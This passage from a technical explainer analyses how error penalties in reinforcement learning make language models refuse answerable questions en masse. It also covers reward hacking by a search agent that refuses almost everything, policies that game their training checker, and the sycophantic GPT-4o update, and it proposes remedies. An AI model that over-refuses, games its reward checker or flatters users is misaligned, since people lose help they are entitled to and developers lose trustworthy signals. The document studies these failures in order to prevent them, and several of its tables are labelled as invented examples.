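β × s(1 − s) × (v₀ − v)

Both expressions contain s(1 − s), which shrinks towards zero as the policy stops answering. The collapse then goes through these steps:

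1. The policy starts out answering 88% of all questions, easy and hard, and loses 1.3 points per question on average.
2. Training lowers v on the hard questions. Because the policy uses much of the same machinery to decide whether to answer any question, v also falls on the easy ones. The easy questions push it back up, but the push from the hard ones is more than seven times as strong.
3. As s approaches zero, so does s(1 − s). The easy questions can no longer raise v by much, and the KL penalty can't either.
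4. The policy now answers almost nothing, and very little in the training signal can change that.

If the policy answers easy and hard questions equally often, the numbers look like this:

| Share of questions answered | s(1 − s) | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| 88% | 0.106 | −1.30 |
| 10% | 0.090 | −0.15 |
| 1% | 0.010 | −0.015 |
| 0.1% | 0.001 | −0.0015 |

The average reward climbs steadily and levels off near zero, as it would in a successful run, so a developer can detect the collapse only by tracking the share of questions answered.

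The KL penalty is also too small to outweigh the gain from total refusal. For a policy that starts out answering 88% of the time, the KL divergence of total refusal is log(1 / 0.12), or about 2.1. With β = 0.01, refusing everything therefore adds a penalty of 0.02 and gains 1.3. Measuring the divergence in the opposite direction, from the starting policy to the new one, would make the penalty grow without limit as s falls, but RLHF doesn't normally do this.

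In Che and colleagues' analysis, the collapse happens only if answering everything loses points on average, the questions share a limited signal for deciding whether to answer, and the policy chooses whether to abstain during training. If each question had its own v, for example, the easy questions would recover.

They then tested the effect on Qwen2.5 1.5B, using trivia questions of mixed difficulty. They restricted the first token to either "answer" or "refuse" so they could read the exact probability of answering. On 500 held-out questions that the model could answer reliably, the median probability of answering fell from nearly 100% to below 1% within ten training steps in all three runs. When they forced the model to answer these questions, it was still right at least 94% of the time, so training had not removed its ability to answer them.

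When Che and colleagues ran a control that removed the rewards for the hard questions and left everything else the same, the model kept answering the easy ones. This suggests that the rewards for the hard questions caused the collapse. In the collapsed model, the reward gradient was zero and the gradient from the KL penalty was almost zero. The algorithm they used doesn't divide by the group's standard deviation, so that step can't be the cause.

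A single run with a 7-billion-parameter model collapsed just as quickly. It recovered after giving no answers for about 6,000 steps, which is longer than most developers would wait.

Che and colleagues built their training mix so that answering every question would lose points, so it doesn't show how often this happens in practice. It may be common on hard questions, since they note that at least 33 of more than 36 frontier models scored below zero at λ = 1 on AA-Omniscience, a 2025 test of factual knowledge.

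Losing points on average doesn't always lead to collapse, though. Without retrieved documents, the Qwen2.5 7B model in Wei and colleagues' study was right on only 39% of the CRAG questions it answered before training, well below the 50% threshold. After training, it still answered a third of the questions, and 74% of those answers were right. If its training questions were as hard as the test questions, it started out losing points on average but still learned to choose which questions to answer.

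### How dividing by the standard deviation removes λ

GRPO's rescaling can also cancel λ, as it did with confidence targets in the prompt, and Che and colleagues show that this moves the threshold. Suppose the policy has nearly stopped answering a question, so that in a group of G samples one attempts an answer and the rest abstain. The attempt earns R, which is 1 if it's right and −λ if it's wrong, and each abstention earns 0. Then:

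mean = R / G

standard deviation = |R| × √(G − 1) / G

advantage of the attempt = (R − R / G) / standard deviation = ±√(G − 1)

The size of R cancels and leaves only its sign. In a group of eight, a right answer gets an advantage of +2.65 and a wrong one −2.65, whether λ is 1 or 100. If the attempt has a chance q of being right, its average advantage is

(2q − 1) × √(G − 1)

This is positive when q is above 1/2, so the threshold is 50% for every λ. With λ = 4.5, the intended threshold is 82%, but training encourages the policy to answer questions it has only a 60% chance of getting right.

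This happens only when the policy attempts a question less than about once per group. When attempts are common, the size of the penalty matters again, and the penalty pushes the policy towards abstaining. On a question with a 60% chance of success, the two effects balance when the policy answers roughly one time in G. When the chance of success is between 50% and 82%, the group size therefore determines how often the policy abstains, and λ has little influence.

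If λ is below 1, the distortion goes the other way. With λ = 1/3, the policy should answer a question it has a 40% chance of getting right. But if the policy rarely attempts the question, GRPO discourages those few attempts. At λ = 1 the intended threshold is already 50%, so the distortion has no effect, which is one reason the main TruthRL model isn't evidence against the distortion.

The same arithmetic may explain why a search agent learned to refuse almost every question. In *To Answer or to Abstain*, Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5 7B to answer questions by searching Wikipedia over several steps. A right answer earned 1, a wrong one 0 and a refusal a fixed amount. With a refusal reward of 0.05, the agent should refuse only when its chance of success is below 5%, but it refused 99.9% of the time. With a refusal reward of 0, the same training produced an agent that got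 49% right.

Zhang and colleagues attribute the result to reward hacking, since refusing is much easier than searching. Their version of GRPO would also contribute if it divides by the standard deviation, as the standard version does. In a group with seven wrong answers and one refusal, the refusal then gets an advantage of +2.65. A right answer in its place would get the same advantage, even though its reward is twenty times as large. Early in training, when the agent can't yet solve most questions, GRPO would therefore reinforce refusals as strongly as right answers.

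Leaving out the division removes this distortion but not the risk of collapse.

### Reporting a confidence and withholding answers later

The remedy that Che and colleagues propose is to take abstention out of training. The policy answers every question and reports a confidence c between 0 and 1, and a separate step withholds answers whose confidence is below the threshold. With y equal to 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

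α × y + 1 − (y − c)²

The squared term is the Brier score, a standard measure of how well probabilities match outcomes. If the answer has a chance q of being right, the average reward is highest when c = q, and its gradient with respect to c is 2(q − c). For example, if a model reports 20% confidence in an answer it gets right 70% of the time, the gradient is 1, which pushes c up. The gradient has no factor like s(1 − s) to shrink it when the reported confidence is low, so the model doesn't get stuck reporting low confidence.

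The correctness term, α × y, keeps a model from getting more reward for a deliberate error than for a real attempt. Without it, a model that has a 30% chance of being right and reports 30% gets 0.79 on average, but it could get 1 by giving an answer that is certainly wrong and reporting 0%. With α = 2, the real attempt gets 1.39 on average and the deliberate error still gets 1. With any α above 1, greater accuracy increases the average reward at every level of confidence.

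Che and colleagues trained the 1.5-billion-parameter model this way on the same mix of questions. The share of questions it would answer in use rose from 47% to about 80%, and its accuracy rose from 43% to 69%. In a single run, the larger model reached 98% and 94%. However, they read the model's confidence from its internal state with a small added predictor, and didn't test confidence stated in words, which most developers would find easiest to use.

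Another advantage is that λ enters only after training, so one model can serve readers with different thresholds without learning to follow a target in the prompt. *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* presents a similar approach, in which a model learns to report calibrated probabilities and abstains when they fall below a level the user chooses.

### Adjusting the penalty during training

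Zhang and colleagues keep abstention in training but change the reward for it from question to question. They first estimate p, the share of attempts at a question that a model trained without refusals gets right. The basic reward for refusing that question is

1 − p^γ

Here γ, called the "courage" factor, is a setting between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.2, refusing a question with a 10% success rate earns 0.37, while attempting it earns 0.10 on average. Refusing a question with an 80% success rate earns only 0.04. Attempts and refusals earn the same when the success rate is about 25%, so this setting works like a λ of about 1/3. With γ = 1, they earn the same at a success rate of 50%.

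A second adjustment compares how often the agent refuses across the whole batch with how often it should, given the estimated success rates. The reward for refusing rises if the agent refuses too rarely and falls if it refuses too often, reaching −1 if it refuses everything.

With γ = 0.2, this prevented the collapse. The agent trained from scratch refused 25% of questions and got 46% right. Starting from a model that had already learned to search, the adjusted reward also did better than a fixed one:

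| Reward for refusing | Right | Wrong | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed at 0.2 | 48.8% | 27.3% | 23.9% |
| Adjusted, γ = 0.2 | 52.9% | 27.9% | 19.2% |

The batch adjustment takes some control away from the developer, because it steers the agent towards a refusal rate based on how often the agent succeeds, regardless of how much harm an error does. Zhang and colleagues also warn that the agent may refuse more often on subjects the model has learned less about, such as minority cultures, so people who ask about them would get fewer answers.

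Bottman and Oblomkov suggest a simpler schedule based on the race. The developer starts with a mild penalty and raises it once the model's accuracy passes the threshold for the higher penalty. For their GSM8K model, this could mean training at λ = 2, where the threshold is 67%, until accuracy exceeds 75%, and then moving to λ = 3. They tested the schedule only on the logic task. Three runs that started with the milder reward kept giving the checkable answer on at least 67% of the relevant problems. Runs that started with the harsher reward fell to between 4% and 15% before partly recovering.

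### Penalising needless refusals

A developer can also penalise refusals directly when she knows that a question has an answer. Liang, Zhai and Kang (2026), in *Abstain-R1*, trained Qwen2.5 3B on a mix of answerable questions and questions that nobody could answer, for example because a necessary number was missing. On unanswerable questions, saying "I don't know" earned 0.3, or 1 if the model also explained correctly what was missing. On answerable ones, a right answer earned 1, a wrong one 0, and "I don't know" lost 0, 0.5 or 1:

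| Penalty for a needless refusal | Answerable: right | Answerable: refused | Unanswerable: refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 48.8% | 18.8% | 9.4% |
| 0 | 46.1% | 36.2% | 82.4% |
| 0.5 | 57.1% | 22.8% | 63.9% |
| 1 | 57.2% | 20.4% | 68.1% |

Without the penalty, the model refused more than a third of the questions it could have tried. A penalty of 0.5 removed most of the extra refusals, and doubling it to 1 changed little. Going from no penalty to 1 raised the share of right answers by 11.1 points and the share of wrong answers by 4.7 points, which is worthwhile unless λ is above about 2.4.

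The size of the effect makes sense from the rewards. Let u be the chance that a question has no answer, p the chance of being right if it has one, and d the penalty for a needless refusal. If the model can explain what is missing, refusing pays when

u > (1 − u) × (p + d)

For p = 60%, the model should refuse when u is above 37.5% if d = 0, and above 61.5% if d = 1.

However, this reward doesn't teach a model to admit ignorance. On an answerable question, a wrong answer earns 0 and "I don't know" loses 1, so even a hopeless guess scores better than refusing. This is equivalent to an error penalty of λ = −0.5. The model learns to recognise faulty questions but to guess on answerable ones. A developer who wants λ = 3 on answerable questions while keeping the penalty of 1 for needless refusals would have to penalise wrong answers by 7.

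### Supervised training first

Fine-tuning on examples before reinforcement learning can also prevent a collapse. After Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned their agent on 5,000 examples of searching, a fixed refusal reward no longer made it refuse everything. The refusal rate rose from 24% with a reward of 0.2 to 44% with a reward of 0.8. The agent began reinforcement learning with 53% accuracy, so with a refusal reward of 0.8 it would have received much more reward by refusing every question than by answering every question, but it still learned to answer some and refuse others.

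KnowRL gives 2 for a right answer, 1 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer. Compared with abstaining, a wrong answer loses 2 and a right one gains 1, so λ is 2 and the threshold is two thirds. When Amatya and colleagues reproduced KnowRL without its first, supervised stage, the model collapsed into refusals. The average condition may be part of the reason. In Wei and colleagues' tests, the same Llama model was right on fewer than half the CRAG questions it answered without documents, though KnowRL's training questions were different.

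Supervised training also helps with the opposite problem, a model that almost never abstains. When Jha and colleagues gave Granite open-ended maths problems, it answered "I don't know" to 0.03% of them. With eight samples per problem, GRPO would produce about one abstention in every 400 problems, too few to learn from. Reinforcement learning alone left the abstention rate at zero. They then fine-tuned the model on medical questions with 30% of the answers replaced at random by "I don't know". After reinforcement learning on the maths problems, this version abstained on 39%, and its share of wrong answers was 26%, about half what it had been at the start.

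But the model trained without the supervised stage got 66% right and 34% wrong, while the one trained with it got only 35% right. The second is better only if λ is above 3.9. Training on random labels teaches a model to abstain, but not when to do so. On MedMCQA, models trained this way were right on 34% to 49% of the questions they answered, no better than the untrained model's 48%, even though some abstained on most questions.

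Labelling the questions that the model gets wrong has had mixed results, although it should work better. With these labels, Granite abstained on 4% to 8% of MedMCQA questions at every λ from 0.33 to 1.2, so the penalty had almost no effect. Wei and colleagues tested a similar method without reinforcement learning. On CRAG, it reduced Llama's wrong answers from 43.5% to 33.1% with almost no loss of right answers. But on GSM8K, where Llama got 83% right before fine-tuning, the same fine-tuned model said "I don't know" to 91% of the problems.

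A model doesn't always need a supervised stage to learn to refuse unanswerable questions. Without one, Liang and colleagues' model still refused 65% of them, but it correctly explained what was missing in only 8.5% of cases, compared with 55% for the full method. Before training, the model already refused some questions, so reinforcement learning had refusals to reward. But the model almost never gave a correct explanation, so it needed examples to learn how.

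## Testing a weight before and after training

The same penalty can make one model refuse every question and leave another answering most of them, so a developer can't safely copy a weight from someone else's system without testing it on her own model. Tests that need no training are a sensible place to start because they rule out many weights with very little compute.

### Pairs the reward should rank correctly

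The first step is to write pairs of answers in which one answer has an extra error but is better in some other way, such as being more relevant or more detailed. Whoever sets the penalty then decides which answer in each pair should win. The developer should highlight the extra error so that nobody misses it.

Each pair puts a limit on the weight. Suppose the flawed answer scores A points higher on everything except factuality, and the error costs w. The combined reward then ranks the sound answer first only if w is greater than A. These invented results are for 100 pairs, 20 at each value of A:

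| A | Deciders prefer the sound answer | Deciders prefer the flawed answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 19 | 1 |
| 0.2 | 17 | 3 |
| 0.3 | 14 | 6 |
| 0.4 | 8 | 12 |
| 0.5 | 3 | 17 |

With w = 0.35, the reward ranks the sound answer first in the top three rows and the flawed one first in the bottom two, so it agrees with the deciders on 79 pairs. It agrees on 75 pairs at 0.45, 71 at 0.25, 61 at 1, and 39 at 0.05. These counts rule out weights of 0.05 and 1 but don't really separate 0.35 from 0.45.

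The pairs on which the reward and the deciders disagree are worth reading. If the deciders reject every wrong drug dose and forgive every wrong date, no single w will fit their choices, so the developer needs separate weights for serious and minor errors. She should also repeat the test with the checker's verdicts in place of the errors she planted. If agreement drops from 79 pairs to 60, the checker is missing errors or rejecting true claims, and changing w won't fix that.

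These pairs don't show when the assistant should say "I don't know", because the policy doesn't know in advance which of its answers are wrong. The developer can test this better by showing the deciders a batch of ten answers to similar questions, seven right and three wrong, and asking whether they would rather have had "I don't know" ten times. If they prefer the answers, their λ is below 7/3, or about 2.3. Batches with eight and nine right answers test whether λ is above 4 and above 9, respectively.

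### Previewing a weight with the best of n samples

Next, the developer samples from the starting policy, perhaps 16 answers to each of several hundred prompts, and stores every score separately. For any weight, she can calculate each answer's total, pick the highest-scoring answer to each prompt, and see how those answers differ from ordinary ones. The checker has to score the answers just once, so trying another weight takes only arithmetic.

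Chen and colleagues did something similar to prepare example answers for their factuality training. They generated ten answers to each prompt, kept the one with the highest factual precision and fine-tuned Llama on the selected answers. Precision rose from 45.0% to 55.9%, but the number of supported claims fell from 23.5 to 17.5 per answer. The fine-tuning also taught the model to reason before answering, so the selection may not explain the whole drop.

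Supported claims rose instead when reinforcement learning later used F / (T + 1), a reward that favours longer answers. A preview therefore has to use exactly the same reward as training.

The preview also has limits. Picking the best of n answers moves the policy by a KL divergence of at most

log n − (n − 1) / n

which is 1.8 for n = 16. A training run that drifts further can change the answers more than the preview suggests. Rare behaviour hardly appears at all. If the starting policy abstains 1% of the time, only 15% of groups of 16 will contain an abstention to pick. And because the preview treats each prompt separately, it can't reveal a policy that learns to refuse hard questions and then starts refusing easy ones too.

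### A sweep of short trainings

The developer now trains the policy briefly at three to five weights, each about double the last, and keeps β and everything else the same. She should train one weight twice with different random seeds to see how much the results vary by chance. The runs also have to be long enough for the reward to rise clearly, which didn't happen when Amatya and colleagues gave one method 11% of its published amount of training.

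She should write down an error limit before she sees any results. In this invented example, human reviewers must find no more than 3 false claims per answer on average, and the answers must win at least 45% of comparisons with the starting model on relevance. Among the settings that meet both conditions, she will choose the one with the most supported claims. The sweep gives these invented results, in which an abstention counts as an answer with no claims:

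| λ | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Unsupported, second checker | Abstained | Relevance win rate | Words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 18.0 | 6.0 | 6.3 | 2% | 50% | 310 |
| 1 | 19.5 | 4.4 | 5.0 | 3% | 54% | 320 |
| 2 | 18.4 | 2.8 | 3.5 | 5% | 53% | 290 |
| 4 | 15.8 | 1.7 | 2.5 | 9% | 49% | 240 |
| 8 | 9.1 | 0.7 | 1.7 | 31% | 34% | 140 |

She can drop λ = 1, which leaves too many errors under both checkers, and λ = 8, which fails on relevance. λ = 2 meets the limit under the checker used in training but not under the second checker. The gap between the two checkers grows from 0.3 claims before training to 1.0 at λ = 8, which suggests that the policy has partly learned to satisfy the checker used in training.

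Human reviewers therefore check 100 answers from each of the two remaining settings, which costs about $800 at $4 an answer. They find an average of 3.4 ± 0.4 false claims per answer at λ = 2 and 2.4 ± 0.3 at λ = 4. She chooses λ = 4 because only it is clearly within the limit. With more money, she could try λ = 3, which might keep more of the supported claims.

The result also lets her check the limit against her estimate of harm. Going from λ = 2 to λ = 4 removes 1.0 false claim and 2.6 supported claims per answer, which is worthwhile only if a false claim does more than 2.6 times as much harm as a supported one does good. Her choice stands if she had estimated a ratio of 3, but if she had estimated 2, the limit is stricter than her estimate justifies and she should reconsider either the limit or the estimate.

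Developers should test the chosen penalty weight on new prompts before the full training run, because chance usually inflates the best result from several trial runs a little. They should take the same measurements on the full run, since problems that are small after a short run can grow with more training.

### How each measurement can mislead

The sweep needs so many columns because a policy can improve on any one of them while getting worse for readers. In short-answer tests by Amatya and colleagues, for example, FactGRPO raised the share of right answers on 1,000 SimpleQA questions from 3.4% to 5.2%. But it also cut abstentions from 81.2% to 41.4%, so wrong answers rose from 15.4% to 53.4%.

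Accuracy on attempted questions is also an incomplete measure. FLAME raised it from 18.1% to 21.5%, while the model abstained more often. Amatya and colleagues are suspicious of this gain because overall accuracy didn't improve. However, wrong answers fell from 15.4% to 11.7%, while right answers fell by only 0.2 points. If that difference isn't due to chance, it benefits anyone whom a wrong answer would harm.

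Precision depends heavily on how answers without claims are scored. Amatya and colleagues found that FAITH's precision on general requests was 10.1% when they counted these answers as zero and 78.1% when they left them out. Counting supported and unsupported claims separately avoids this problem, but off-topic facts can still inflate the count of supported claims. Comparing the answers' relevance with that of the starting model's answers can detect such facts, although the judge may under-penalise errors in an answer it otherwise rates highly.

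Length and abstention rates are also hard to interpret alone. A drop from 310 words to 240 could mean less padding or fewer useful facts, and the number of supported claims helps show which. An abstention rate of 9% is good if the policy abstains on questions it would get wrong, but bad if it abstains on questions it would get right. The developer can check this by comparing abstention rates on questions the starting model usually gets right with those on questions it usually gets wrong.

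A second checker helps, but Amatya and colleagues found that checkers give unstable results. When they scored the same answers twice, the two runs extracted identical lists of claims for fewer than half of the answers. Replacing the judge changed up to a third of the labels on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions. Checking biographies against Wikipedia instead of web search changed which method ranked first. Two checkers that use the same search engine will probably make many of the same mistakes.

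Human reviewers can find those shared mistakes, but they also disagree with one another and can read only a small sample. If one answer in 200 contains a dangerous error, reviewers who read 100 answers have a 61% chance of seeing none. The developer therefore needs a separate set of high-stakes questions that get more human review than ordinary ones.

### From symptom to remedy

When the trained model behaves badly, the error penalty is often not the first thing to change:

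| Symptom | Likely cause | First remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Short answers | The reward favours precision but gives little or nothing for detail | Add a reward for supported claims that levels off as their number grows |
| Off-topic facts | Every true claim earns the same, whether or not it answers the question | Give credit only for relevant claims |
| Vague wording | A vague true claim earns as much as a specific one | Give specific claims more value, for example with a checklist of facts |
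| Blanket refusals | Answering loses points on average | Go back to a checkpoint that still answers, and lower λ |
| Confident inventions | The policy almost never abstains in training, or false claims earn bonuses from other scores | Fine-tune on well-placed abstentions, or remove the bonuses |

Short answers can also come from a checker that rejects too many true claims. To test for this, the developer can run the checker on answers that people have already verified and measure the share of claims it rejects. If that share is high, extra reward for detail will only hide the problem.

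When a model gives blanket refusals, forcing it to answer, as Che and colleagues did, can show whether it can still answer correctly. Confidently invented claims require inspecting the scores directly, because a heavier penalty has no effect on those the checker accepts.

She should make one change at a time and repeat the short sweep after each. Relevance credit, for instance, often makes answers shorter, so if she changed it together with λ, she could not tell which change caused the loss of detail.

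### When a new reward weakens an old one

A weight that works today can stop working when someone adds another reward. The April 2025 update to GPT-4o is the best-documented case, although the problem was flattery rather than factual errors. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update made the model noticeably more sycophantic. It tried to please users, for example by validating their doubts or urging them to act on impulse.

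The update combined several changes to how the model used feedback, memory and newer data. One was an extra reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI presents this as an early assessment and reports no experiment that removed the changes one at a time, so it is unclear how much the extra reward contributed.

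Adding a new reward can weaken the main one even if nobody changes the old weight. Suppose the main reward has a standard deviation of 1 among answers to the same prompt, and an unrelated new reward has one of 0.75. The total then has a standard deviation of 1.25. GRPO divides by that number, so the main reward loses a fifth of its influence. The loss is greater if the new reward also favours answers that the main one penalises.

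A new reward can also weaken the penalty for factual errors. If users like confident claims, and each one earns an extra 0.5 whether or not it is true, the threshold at λ = 3 falls from 75% to 62.5%.

OpenAI's tests didn't stop the release. Its standard evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new model in a live comparison seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no deployment test for sycophancy and decided to trust the users' reactions. Those reactions were a poor check because the update had trained the model on the same kind of approval. OpenAI also says it had used its hallucination tests more to track progress than to block a launch.

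OpenAI finished releasing the update on 25 April, changed the model's system prompt two days later to limit the damage, and began restoring the previous version on 28 April. In its shorter account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI promised to refine its training and add safeguards for honesty. In the longer one, it said it was adding sycophancy tests to its release process and would treat problems with hallucination, deception, reliability or personality as reasons to block a launch. It also promised to give more weight to hands-on testing and to let volunteers try some models before release.

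These changes would also help with factual errors, but a developer shouldn't wait until launch to look for such errors. Whenever she adds or changes a reward, she can rerun the pairs and the best-of-n preview within a day or so, and repeat the short trainings if the results have changed.

### What developers publish about factual errors

A later update to GPT-5 suggests why retesting matters. The update was aimed at sensitive conversations, but accuracy on SimpleQA fell from 46% to 44% and the hallucination rate rose from 49% to 52%. OpenAI reported these small declines in performance in an October 2025 addendum to the GPT-5 system card (a report on a model's safety tests).

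The second update, on 29 October 2026, made the free version of ChatGPT briefer and less flattering. According to Infobae's *ChatGPT gratis responde más corto y adula menos, pero cometió más errores* (2026), the new version of GPT-6 Luna had higher factual error rates than the version from three weeks earlier on all six of OpenAI's measures, but lower rates than GPT-5.6 Luna from August. OpenAI showed these rates in a chart but did not state the numbers in the text.

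Answers to HealthBench's medical questions became 12% shorter, and the length-adjusted score fell from 50.4 to 48.2. On the harder questions it fell from 27.2 to 22.8. These results show that a model can become less flattering and less accurate at the same time, but they don't prove that a change in the reward caused the errors.

The size of an improvement depends on whether errors are counted per claim or per response. AIgazine, reporting on OpenAI's card for GPT-5.2, says that 0.8% of the model's claims were wrong, compared with 1.5% for GPT-5.1, a fall of almost half. The share of responses with at least one major error fell by about a third, from 8.8% to 5.8%. The per-response rate is more useful to someone who relies on a whole answer.

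The choice of questions also matters. The hallucination section of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) covers cases that users had flagged. These are a good source of difficult questions, but users flag only the errors they notice, so subjects where mistakes usually go unnoticed will be underrepresented.

Published rates can also change without any change to the model. Fortune (2026) compared archived copies of OpenAI's launch page for GPT-6 Astra and found that the model's listed hallucination rate fell from 4.2% to 2% on the first day, while the rate for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, fell from 12.2% to 9.4%. OpenAI said it had made fixes so that the figures were its best estimate of the available models' performance. Astra's rate was about a third of Sol's before the correction and about a fifth after it. Later that month, OpenAI also corrected Astra's HealthBench results because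 it had configured the test wrongly.

The newest of these models is GPT-6.2, which OpenAI added to ChatGPT in November 2026. GeekWeek's *Najmądrzejsza wersja ChatGPT już jest. OpenAI każe za to płacić* reports that it hallucinates much less but refuses legitimate requests slightly more often in tests with difficult prompts.

Several of Anthropic's published measures concern honesty more than factual precision. *Honesty & Hallucinations* is an online summary of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, an earlier 2026 model. It reports an honesty rate of 80.0% on questions with false premises, up from 76.0% for Claude Opus 4.6. On MASK, which tests whether pressure can make a model assert things it believes to be false, Mythos Preview scored 95.4% and Opus 4.6 scored 90.3%. A model that believed its own mistakes could score perfectly on MASK and still often be wrong. Anthropic also tests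 for "input hallucinations", such as claiming to have a tool that nobody provided.

An outsider can't infer the error penalty from any of these rates, because a lower rate could come from a heavier penalty, better training data, more use of search or more frequent abstention. In its account of the GPT-4o update, OpenAI says that the relative weighting of reward signals shapes a model's behaviour. It lists correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like the answers among the things it considers, but doesn't give the weight of any of them.
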